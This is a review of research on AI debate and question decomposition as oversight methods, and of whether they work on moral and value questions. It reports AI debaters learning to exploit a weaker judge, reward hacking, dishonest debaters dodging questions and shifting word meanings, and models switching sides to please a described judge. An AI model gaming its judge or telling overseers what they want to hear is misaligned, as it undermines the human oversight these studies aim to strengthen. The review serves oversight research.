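| Judges | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |

The paper's summary gives the skeptics' result as an improvement of 4.7%. This is the percentage-point difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, not their gain during debates, which was 7 points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so we can't conclude that skeptics did better with two advisers than with one. The study also did not establish that debate's advantage was larger for mainstream judges than for skeptics (p = 0.13).

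Before any debate, skeptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges (62.0% against 64.2%), so their general attitude to the pandemic was evidently a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim right. Someone can distrust official advice and still know that a cloth mask filters less than a surgical one. The skeptics' 7-point gain therefore doesn't measure how many of them gave up their skepticism.

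Much of debate's advantage came from helping judges keep answers that were already right. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, with no opponent to give the judge a reason to keep it, the judge still held that answer at the end in only 39.5% of 76 sessions.

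Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who were confident and wrong. Among judges who began with at least 70% confidence in a wrong answer, 33.3% moved to the right one after debate and 41.9% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer among equally confident judges who began with the right answer, as 13.1% abandoned it after debate and 26.7% after consultancy.

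### Judges with mistaken beliefs about technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports results from 507 people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. They first asked each person a general question, for example whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly at supersonic speed. They used the answers to separate people whose general belief was correct from people whose belief was mistaken.

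The debates were about more specific claims. In one, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. A person who thinks such aircraft never existed will find the false one more plausible. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The copies had no hidden text to quote, and the researchers told the judges not to look anything up.

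In the main debate condition, 92 people each judged one debate. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), as 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Among the 45 people with a mistaken general belief, the number with the right answer rose from 9 to 20, so more than half were still wrong after the debate. This increase was large but not significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

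Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. It changed more minds than debate did, but 16 people moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges changed their answer in more than a third of consultancies but only about a quarter of debates.

If the 92 people had judged a moral question with no known answer, we would know that 23 of them changed their minds, but we couldn't separate the 19 improvements from the 4 mistakes. If we measured success by how many people changed their minds, consultancy would look like the better method.

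To test whether a correction spreads to related claims, the researchers had another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same subject. For example, someone who now believes that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier to believe that one crashed on a commercial flight in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the second figure was not significantly above chance. Its plausible range ran from 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether the benefit carried over.

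Accuracy was highest when the researchers combined judgments by vote. They grouped people who had judged the same debate into threes afterwards. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by each person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. When people instead discussed the question in small groups after the debate, accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%.

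When all the AI judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right. On three-judge panels, 25.8% of correct minority judges abandoned the right answer during discussion, while 17.7% of incorrect ones adopted it. On seven-judge panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed when panels combined different models with different personas, though it's unclear from the study which of the two made the difference. A panel discussing a moral question could show the same conformity, and an observer might mistake it for a considered consensus.

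### AI judges and training

The evidence on whether AI judges could replace people is mixed. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with personas modelled on the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. In the technology study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a particular general belief. Debate then made it slightly more accurate if the belief was correct and slightly less accurate if the belief was mistaken. A judge that becomes more committed to its starting view after a debate would be a poor choice for questions on which starting views differ.

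*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a simpler format in which the judge can see everything. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In three of the five debater-judge pairs tested, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over a consultancy in which the proposer argued for its own solution. It made no difference in the other two.

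The critic helped when it could recognise correct solutions better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In one judge-critic pair where the critic did not help, the judge working without a critic had solved the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this fell to 16 to 31%, because the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

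None of these experiments trained the AI debaters on the verdicts, although debate is meant to be a training method. Few studies have done such training so far. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes work that fine-tuned a language model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. Judges became more accurate as the debater improved, while none of the consultancy methods tested showed a significant trend of this kind. The literature review in the technology study describes two more training studies, both from 2026. Wells and co-authors trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and co-authors found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning high marks without doing the task properly) than standard training with AI feedback.

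On mathematics problems, researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers and see when a debater wins with bad arguments. In training on moral questions, debaters could learn to exploit the judge while their win rates and the judge's confidence still looked fine. People could check the arguments for falsehoods or manipulation, but they would be relying on their own judgment, which the method was supposed to improve.

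### What produced the gains

Debate helped most when the debaters could tell the judge something new. The hidden stories are the clearest example, but the technology study fits too. Its human judges knew little about the subjects, while the AI debaters had probably seen the relevant facts in training. The paper suggests that debate may help more when it supplies missing information than when it has to change an existing belief.

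Value questions often involve missing information too. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a country should treat everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. The judge may not know how such laws have affected donations elsewhere, and may never have thought about people who never hear about the law. Debaters can raise both points, but the judge still has to decide whether silence can count as consent. The debaters have no hidden document that answers this, so this part of the question resembles the tasks on which Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain.

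The comparison isn't exact, because those tasks had answers that a better reasoner could work out. A debater might similarly notice that a judge's view about organ donation conflicts with their view about inheritance, where people also have to make their wishes explicit. The judge might be glad to know this, even though it isn't a new fact about the world. None of these experiments measured that kind of help.

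Debaters in the story experiments could also prove that their quotations were real, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. Rahman and colleagues gave the AI systems sources to cite, and two AI models that reviewed the transcripts both found appeals to conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates. Emotional appeals were rare. Such proof is not essential, since people in the technology study improved without it, but it gives a judge something to accept without further argument.

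Quotations settle disputes about a story because the question is about the story. A debater on a value question can also quote things, such as the wording of a promise, the text of a law or a dying patient's request, but these quotations establish only what somebody said or wrote. The judge can be sure what the patient asked for and still not know whether the family should do it. A verified quotation from a famous philosopher would not answer that question either.

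In all these experiments, one side defended something false. When that side contradicts the text or invents a detail, its opponent can point this out. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. In the study of programming and logic puzzles, the gains also came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, for instance after the critic found an input that made a program fail.

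On a value question, both debaters may be able to argue without saying anything false. In a debate about organ donation, one may be right that an opt-out system would provide more organs, and the other may be right that some people would become donors without having agreed. If neither says anything false, catching lies won't decide the question, and the advantage may go to the better speaker.

The researchers also chose questions that people agree about once they have read the text. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This selection makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it removes the questions on which informed people disagree. Michael and colleagues selected questions in a similar way, and their debaters still thought that about 10% of them were completely ambiguous or arguable.

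Michael and colleagues explain that judges had to choose the answer the question writer had marked as correct, so a debate about an ambiguous question became a debate about what the writer had in mind. In real use there is no question writer, so the right reading depends on the judge's own goals and values, which the debaters must find out. Michael and colleagues worry that a debater could persuade a judge to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests.

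Judges in that study also had a chance to learn from their mistakes. After each debate they saw the correct answer, and a leaderboard ranked them by the score

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ended the debate after one round with 80% on the correct answer scored about −0.32, while one who stayed at 50% scored −1. Over many debates, judges could learn when to be confident and when to ask for more evidence. This training can't explain all of the gains, because people in the technology study judged only one debate each, but it may help to explain why accuracy was so high.

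To give the same feedback on a value question, researchers would need to know p, which requires knowing the correct answer. They could instead correct judges on the facts or score them by their agreement with other people. Scoring by agreement is risky because a judge could do well by learning what is popular. Khan and colleagues selected their human judges partly by agreement with one another, to avoid using the correct answers. That worked for story questions with unambiguous answers, on which careful readers should agree. On a moral question, the same procedure might remove thoughtful people who hold a minority view.

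The result about critics is similarly hard to apply to moral questions. Before using debate on programming problems, developers can test whether the critic recognises correct solutions better than the judge does. They can't run this test on a moral question without first deciding which answers are correct. They could instead check whether the critic notices more relevant considerations than the judge, or makes fewer factual mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats transfer to tasks that are harder to verify as a hypothesis, and suggests that a critic might break a vague overall judgment into smaller objections that a judge can evaluate more reliably.

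### Changing minds on charged topics

The best case for carry-over is that debate improved people's judgments on a charged topic, even among people with general views outside the mainstream. In the COVID-19 study, skeptics gained as much accuracy as the mainstream judges, and a third of the confidently wrong answers in the debates became right. The skeptics did not simply vote for the side they started on, which is a common worry about judges in moral debates. In the technology study, people with mistaken general beliefs more than doubled their number of right answers after reading about 600 words of argument.

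The comparison with consultancy strengthens this case. People heard two equally fluent AI systems and tended to move towards the one that was right, so they weren't just deferring to fluency. If people can listen to both sides of a dispute about a pandemic and change their minds for good reasons, we might expect them to have at least some of that ability when they discuss euthanasia or immigration. Having an opponent may also help whether or not the question has a known answer, because judges who hear the other side are harder to talk out of a view by one-sided persuasion. This seems useful for views about promises as well as views about masks.

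However, there were still facts to cite on these topics. A skeptic who becomes convinced that masks filter well may still oppose a mask mandate because they think people should be free to refuse. People in these studies changed their minds about claims for which evidence was available, but the studies did not test whether their values changed.

The judges' prior beliefs were also less of an obstacle than the term "prior beliefs" suggests. Skeptics and mainstream judges began with similar accuracy on the COVID-19 claims. The technology study deliberately used unfamiliar subjects, on which people have weaker beliefs, and its judges began the main debate condition with an average confidence of 58%. Few people feel they have much at stake in a subject like the history of supersonic aviation. People often hold moral convictions more confidently, and those convictions are often more closely tied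 to their community, so they may be harder to change. Protection against one-sided persuasion is also clearly good only when the judge's original view was right. For example, a judge with a cruel view about prisoners might keep it because an opponent defended it.

The technology study excluded subjective questions, though its researchers had considered using them. They reasoned that a change in people's beliefs would not show that their judgment had improved, and so would not show that debate gives a better signal for training honest AI systems. They plan to study such questions separately, with measures such as bias and fairness.

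In his talk, Michael argues that even complete success on factual questions would leave the problem of values unsolved. He thinks some people go too far in hoping that, if debate makes an AI system truthful, we can simply ask it what we ought to do. We can agree on reasonable standards for factual truth, but people want different things, so which arguments are relevant in a debate depends on whose values are at issue. People may not say what they actually want, and they may want something different after reflection. A debate they judge now doesn't directly show what they would want then.

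Michael proposes an experiment in which people write down what they want from an AI system, reflect with the help of another AI, and then revise what they wrote. The experiment tests whether they can look back and say they were mistaken at the start. An audience member asked how anyone would know that the revised version was better. Michael accepted that people could be manipulated into thinking so, and said researchers would need to work out when such a judgment can be trusted.

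## Experiments that break a question into smaller ones

Amplification only works if people can split a question, answer the parts and combine the answers without losing anything important. Researchers call this approach factored cognition. In its strictest form, a person must be able to answer each subquestion without knowing the larger question.

Self-contained questions are easier to find about facts than about values. Someone can test whether 91 is prime without knowing why the question was asked. "How much does liberty matter?" is harder to answer by itself, because the answer depends on which liberty is at stake and what people would get for giving it up.

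### Problems with one right answer

In late 2018, a group of 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One puzzle was to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

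Goldhaber and Evans estimate in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. They came within 0.00000001 of the right answer on one of the unsolved puzzles. On another, a chain of 41 players failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found in ten minutes.

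One player remembered making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. At other times, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans do not conclude that decomposition fails. Their players had little practice, and only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people.

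The website accepts only the right answer, so the players knew they had not finished. If 41 people took turns working out whether a law is just, and everyone after the third person built on that person's mistake, they might agree on an answer without ever discovering the mistake.

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI used decomposition inside debates (*Writeup*). They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team wanted questions with clearly one right answer. Several candidates proved unsuitable because, when the researchers tried to write the dishonest argument, they found a reasonable case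 for a different answer, as would be normal on a value question.

The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore made each debater support an answer with two to four short subclaims. The opponent could object to any of them, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. The judge then decided the whole debate on the narrow claim in the final round.

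Splitting the argument made ambiguity harder to deal with. In a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would imply a spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and a judge who saw only that part might not notice the switch.

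Barnes and colleagues addressed this by letting a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that did not yet know which part would be attacked. The debater could show the judge any inconsistent answers. Questioning an earlier copy is possible with AI systems, and the researchers designed rules to imitate it with people. They found the method promising in several practical examples.

The same technique could help with ambiguous words like "freedom". A debater might argue that a vaccination law protects freedom because healthy people can do more, and then that the law must stay because nobody should trade away freedom from coercion. Both meanings are familiar, but the argument is valid only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout. An opponent can expose the switch even if the two sides disagree on how much freedom matters, so this benefit plausibly carries over to value judgments.

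Dishonest debaters also won by "breaking down the problem in the wrong way". Every subclaim was true, but together they led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to attack such a breakdown than when they presented their own, so the researchers had both sides present their arguments at the same time. In physics, a wrong answer is a sign that the breakdown is flawed, but on a value question, a breakdown that leaves out something important may lead to an answer that looks as reasonable as any other.

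The rules also required the judge to accept any claim both debaters agreed on, on the assumption that at least one was honest. This is sensible for a claim about buoyancy. But if both debaters agree to compare two policies by their effects on health and liberty, a judge who also cares about who pays for them would have to set that concern aside.

### Questions about somebody else's opinion

The research organisation Ought wanted AI to help with open-ended questions such as "What career should I pursue?" Its experiments used easier questions, where it could tell which answer was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that participants at first split up the work of doing a task, such as listing all the nouns in a sentence. From March 2019 they instead split up the work of evaluating answers, such as deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer. Checking an answer is often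 easier than finding one, and people or AI systems that can already produce good answers do not need their work split up.

In one experiment, a judge had to decide what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it and gave different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts could not lie about quotations. Each question started a new game, in which another judge chose between the experts' two answers in the same way. Each line of questioning ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking anything further.

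In an extreme case, a game went through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore, which is also how debate avoids a large tree. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

The question in these games is about a value judgment, but it has a factual answer. A judge who loves the album can still correctly work out that the reviewer hated it. So even complete success would have shown only that people can identify someone else's opinion from fragments, not that they can form a good opinion of their own this way. Identifying someone else's opinion is still useful for finding out what a user wants.

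Ought (2020) tested single steps more carefully, using Roger Ebert film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each participant judged how likely one step was to hold, without seeing the other steps. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

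Judges who saw only the main claim were no better than chance. Their accuracy was 65% with quotations directly under the main claim, and 69% with a layer of subclaims in between. Ought could not tell whether the extra layer helped. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, the accuracy of the deeper arguments fell as low as 55%, because people disagreed widely about the same step.

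Answers in this task could be checked only in a limited sense, because the right answer was whatever the expert who had read the review was confident about. When the researchers went through the errors, they decided that some of the main claims were not clearly true or false. In 5 of the 12 cases where the method rejected a claim marked as true, they listed the claim's ambiguity as one of the reasons.

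Breaking the review into quotations could also lose the evidence. In one paragraph, a reviewer describes how a woman deals with an old racist at work, gets stuck in traffic behind a smoking truck and has a stranger spoil the novel she is reading. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better. Some personal decisions are similar. Fifty small slights may give someone good reason to leave a job, even if none of them would seem important to a judge who saw only that one.

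The rule that every step must pass would not suit many value questions either. It makes sense when a conclusion needs all of its premises, but not when someone has several independent reasons for a choice and only one of them is wrong.

Evans (2020) shared these results on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai commented there that they did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update. When someone asked whether anyone was still working on the idea, Andreas Stuhlmueller of Ought replied that Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI were interested, and pointed to related work on models that reason in small, locally coherent steps (*All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*). The recursive debate protocols of 2025 and 2026 still split claims into subclaims, but the main results about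 them are mathematical proofs.

### Book summaries without an answer key

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by decomposition, even though a book has no single correct summary. An algorithm cut the book into passages and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating the process until one summary was left. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the model learned from their choices.

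The people giving this feedback had to read only the text that the model had just summarised, not the whole book. At the higher levels, that text was itself a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues calculated that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. They describe their method as a form of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen. Two people read each book in full, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but the average rating was still well below that of the human summaries. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better.

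This is the closest of these experiments to a value question, because success meant people thought the summary was good. It shows that researchers can measure progress without a known answer if people's standards are similar enough. The researchers helped create that similarity through their instructions, for example by telling people to judge how good a summary was for its length, so that the model could not succeed just by writing more. Everyone could apply this standard, even though no fact about the book makes it the right one.

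The summaries of whole books received significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, because mistakes at each level accumulate. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A person reading only the summaries at the next level would have had no reason to doubt it.

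Other information can disappear without a mistake at any level. If two characters gradually come to resent each other, each sign of it may be too small to include in a chapter summary, so the resentment could be missing from the book's summary even if it is a main theme. More training on the upper levels did not solve these problems. A model trained only on the opening part of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it.

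GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can process a whole novel at once, so they should be better at telling a dance from a proposal. But people giving feedback still cannot tell whether a theme is missing if they have read only the chapter summaries.

Wu and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, in which another model used the summaries to answer questions about the story. It did better with the longer summaries from one level below the top than with the final summary. So the summary that scores best on a test of preserved facts may not be the one a reader would want. Readers also cared about coherence, and the model-written summaries often read like lists of events.

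The test readers had read the books, so they knew more than anyone who had judged the parts and could tell that the final summaries were worse. With a moral question, we can also compare an answer built from parts with a judgment about the whole, but it is less clear which to trust. The judgment about the whole may include something the parts left out, like the resentment in the novel, or it may be the kind of quick reaction that decomposition was supposed to improve on.

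### How splitting a question can change its answer

Something can also go wrong when every subanswer is right and nothing is missing. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies and cares about health and liberty equally, so each has a weight of 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, policy A scores 0.8 for health and 0.3 for liberty, while policy B scores 0.4 and 0.8. The totals are:

A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

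B: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

So B wins. Suppose someone splits health into three subquestions, about deaths, illness and disability, and each policy scores the same on all three as it did on health overall. If the person combining the answers weighs those three and liberty equally, health gets three quarters of the weight and A wins. Splitting liberty into three instead, for example movement, work and privacy, makes B win by much more.

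| Split | Weight of health | Weight of liberty | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Health into three | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| Liberty into three | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.70 |

Only the number of subquestions changes between rows. The health and liberty scores stay the same, so nobody has learned anything new about the policies. Splitting the health question does not have to change the winner. If each of the three health questions had a weight of one sixth, B would still win by 0.60 to 0.55.

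The two policies tie when health has a weight of 5/9, or about 56%, so A wins if the split leads people to give health any more weight than that. This takes a much smaller change than tripling the importance of health, which few people would do just because it appears on three lines.

Decision researchers studied this problem long before anyone proposed amplification. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) examined whether people give an attribute, such as health in this example, more weight when it is divided into parts. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) and Bateman and co-authors (1997) examined the related problem that the values people put on the parts of something may not add up to the value they put on the whole.

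A person might be willing to pay $30 to clean up any one of three lakes, but only $40 to clean up all three. If an AI system asked about each lake separately and added up the answers, it would conclude that cleaning up all three was worth $90 to this person. The person may still be rational, since someone who wants a clean place to swim gains less from a second lake than from the first. In that case the separate answers are all correct and the mistake is to add them. But the person might also be offering $30 as a general gesture of support for clean water, whatever the question is about. We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

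A factual total, by contrast, does not depend on how we divide up what we are counting. If a hospital has 900 patients and we divide one of its wards into three rooms, it still has 900 patients. A clerk who mistakenly enters the number for the whole ward three times, once for each room, will get a larger total, but a recount will expose the error. We have nothing similar to count that would tell us how much weight health should have.

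We can still detect an inconsistency, such as when a person gives health half the weight in one version of the question and three quarters in another. The weight probably should not have changed, but the inconsistency doesn't tell us which weight is right. The number of lines on the page may have influenced the person. Or "health" may have first made them think only of deaths, and the split may have reminded them that some people would live with a disability for decades. In that case, the new weight may be an improvement.

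### Can the person who combines the answers fix this?

Supporters of decomposition can reasonably reply that a person doesn't have to add up the subanswers mechanically. In amplification, the person who asks about deaths, illness and disability also combines the answers, so they can notice that three of the four questions are about health and reduce their weights. Decomposition may even make this easier, because other people can question the weights once they are written down. When someone judges two policies as a whole, nobody else can see how much weight they gave to health.

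Some of the evidence supports this. Wu and colleagues point out that a person with access to every level of summary can trace a suspicious fact in the final summary back to the original text. A person could similarly trace a surprising verdict back to the weight that produced it, which should not be difficult with only four subquestions.

The experiments also show that people can fail to notice when subclaims don't add up to the claim they are meant to support. In Ought's study, one claim was that a reviewer was glad about the worldwide distribution of a film's political statement, even though China had banned the film. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the political statement and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges overlooked the gap between the subclaims and the claim. The researchers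 listed a failure to notice missing evidence as a reason in eight of the nine cases where the method accepted a false claim.

The judges in that study had little chance to correct anything else, because each saw only one step and a fixed rule combined their answers. In the book experiment, people at each level likewise judged a summary only against the text directly below it. Hiding the rest of the tree saves time, but someone who sees only the three health questions can't tell that liberty has just one. A large tree could contain many such imbalances, even if each person behaves sensibly.

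An opponent might help here. Ought suggested letting critics explain their objections instead of only giving quotations, and Barnes and colleagues let debaters object to the overall structure of an argument. A debater who would lose because health is counted three times has a strong reason to point this out. The other debater could reply that deaths, illness and disability are different things and that each deserves its own weight. The judge would then have to decide how much weight each deserves, and counting again would not settle that.

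Supporters can also argue that decomposition is useful even if it never settles the weights, because it isolates the factual premises of a moral dispute. Policy A's score of 0.8 for health might combine a forecast of hospital admissions with a judgment about whether it is worse for many people to be ill for a week or for a few to be disabled for life. Once these are separate questions, evidence can improve the forecast. If the better forecast raised A's health score from 0.8 to 0.95, A would win by 0.625 to 0.60 under the original weights.

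This seems to be the strongest case for using decomposition on value questions. The accuracy results for film reviews give it some support, since breaking up an argument helped people judge claims about a text they had not read, but this support is weak because the results depended so much on the cut-offs.

It is also rarely possible to separate facts from values completely. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a rule that mentions gender. An AI system can follow such a rule only if it recognises gender correctly, and several commercial classifiers that made errors on 1% of white men failed on up to 34% of black women. A government could agree on the right weight for equal treatment and still treat people unequally because the system applying the rule made a factual error. Value judgments can also be hidden inside factual questions. For example, forecasting "serious illness"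 requires someone to decide what counts as serious.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also suggests that people may give better answers when the question includes a reason, as in "Do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?" A person could consider the subanswers one at a time in this way and judge the two policies as a whole after each, without assigning weights. That would avoid the arithmetic problem, but the way the question was split might still influence the judgment. Someone who has just read three points about health and one about liberty may lean towards policy A.

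## AI models debating moral and subjective questions

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues is the most direct test of debate on value questions. Four AI models debated subjective questions, and a fifth judged the debates. The study could measure who won and how often the verdicts agreed, but not whether the verdicts were right.

### Questions, debaters and judge

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions. Of these, 200 were short moral scenarios with two possible actions, 50 came from psychology papers on moral and causal judgment, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Some of the scenarios are real dilemmas. In one, a doctor hired by the police to castrate a sex offender has to decide whether to do it. Others have an answer few people would dispute. In one of these, you decide whether to amuse your friends with a joke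 about the height of a shopper who can't reach the top shelf.

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before the debates, the researchers asked each model every question several times, told it not to stay neutral, and treated its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer.

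The models almost always repeated their answers when the wording stayed the same, but rewording changed at least one model's answer on more than half of the questions. If the four models had changed their answers independently, each would have done so on about 17% of the questions. The study removed every question on which rewording changed an answer. This made sense, because a model without a stable answer can't argue for or against its own view. But these were also the questions most sensitive to wording, and verdicts on them might have been much less stable than the verdicts in the study.

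The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was weaker than any of the debaters. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and could not concede. In the simultaneous debates, every model argued both sides of each question, and the judge read the arguments in both orders. In the sequential debates, the first speaker chose a side and the second had to defend the other. The researchers also ran consultancies for comparison.

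### Debaters adapted to the judge

Before a sequential debate or a consultancy, the researchers gave a model a description of the judge, and the model then chose which side to defend. They wrote each description to conflict with the model's own answer. For example, one model answered that duty mattered more than retribution, so they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

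The models often switched to the side they could expect the judge to like. When the researchers left out the description of the judge, the models rarely abandoned their own answers. The two GPT models switched more often when they would face an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often when they would advise the judge without one.

These descriptions were fictional. The actual judge received no persona, only an instruction to be analytical and objective. The study therefore does not show whether adapting to a judge's views works. Adapting may even have made the debaters win less often, since they did better when they defended their own answers.

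On a question of personal preference, a debater should adapt to the judge, for example by making the case for Alaska to a traveller who hates heat. Adapting to the judge is harder to justify on a moral question, because a vindictive judge would hear the case for revenge. An opponent who has to take the other side gives some protection against this. But in debate as first proposed, both systems may open with the same answer, and if both have learned to guess what the judge already thinks, they may have nothing to debate. If the judge's view rested on a factual mistake, one of them might still win by pointing it out.

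### The second speaker's advantage

Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than half of them. The exception was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 76% of the debates.

The second speaker has the last word and, with three turns each, can reply to three arguments while the first speaker can reply to only two. If these advantages explain the result, many of these debates resemble the two-by-two example in which neither side has a winning argument. The same group later used only simultaneous debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, to avoid favouring the second speaker.

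However, the way the debaters got their sides may also have helped the second speaker. The first speaker often gave up its own answer to please the fictional judge, which left that answer to the second speaker. Suppose the first speaker did this in 60% of debates, and the real judge agreed with the abandoned answer 85% of the time, whoever spoke first. The second speaker would then win

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57%

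of the debates, or about 165 out of 290, even if speaking order had no effect. Chance alone would produce that many wins only about 1% of the time, so the result would look like a clear order effect. The 60% and 85% are invented for the example, but the researchers could rule out this explanation by assigning sides at random and having each model defend each side both first and second.

### Why debaters did better with their own answers

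Carro and colleagues compared the debaters using Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should beat the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini −88.3, which predicts that o3 would win 76% of the time; it won 80%. The researchers then gave every model two ratings, one for debates in which it defended its own answer and one for debates in which it argued against that answer. All four models did better when defending their own answers.

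Carro and colleagues interpret this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the models also did better with their own answers in consultancy, where there was no opponent. And a debater who argues for an assigned side is not obviously lying, just as a lawyer's closing speech is not taken as a statement of personal belief. The study didn't record whether debaters said anything false or whether opponents exposed it.

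The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own answer. It rated the arguments against the debater's own answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. This makes the result more puzzling, because debaters lost more often when they argued that side. Carro and colleagues suggest that people have to work harder to lie and so tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this applies to AI. Defending an unpopular conclusion, such as that the joke about the short shopper is fine, may also take more explanation.

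A rival explanation is that the judge and the debaters acquired similar moral leanings in training. A debater defending its own answer would then usually be defending the judge's answer too, and could win with a worse argument. This would also explain why the advantage appeared in consultancy.

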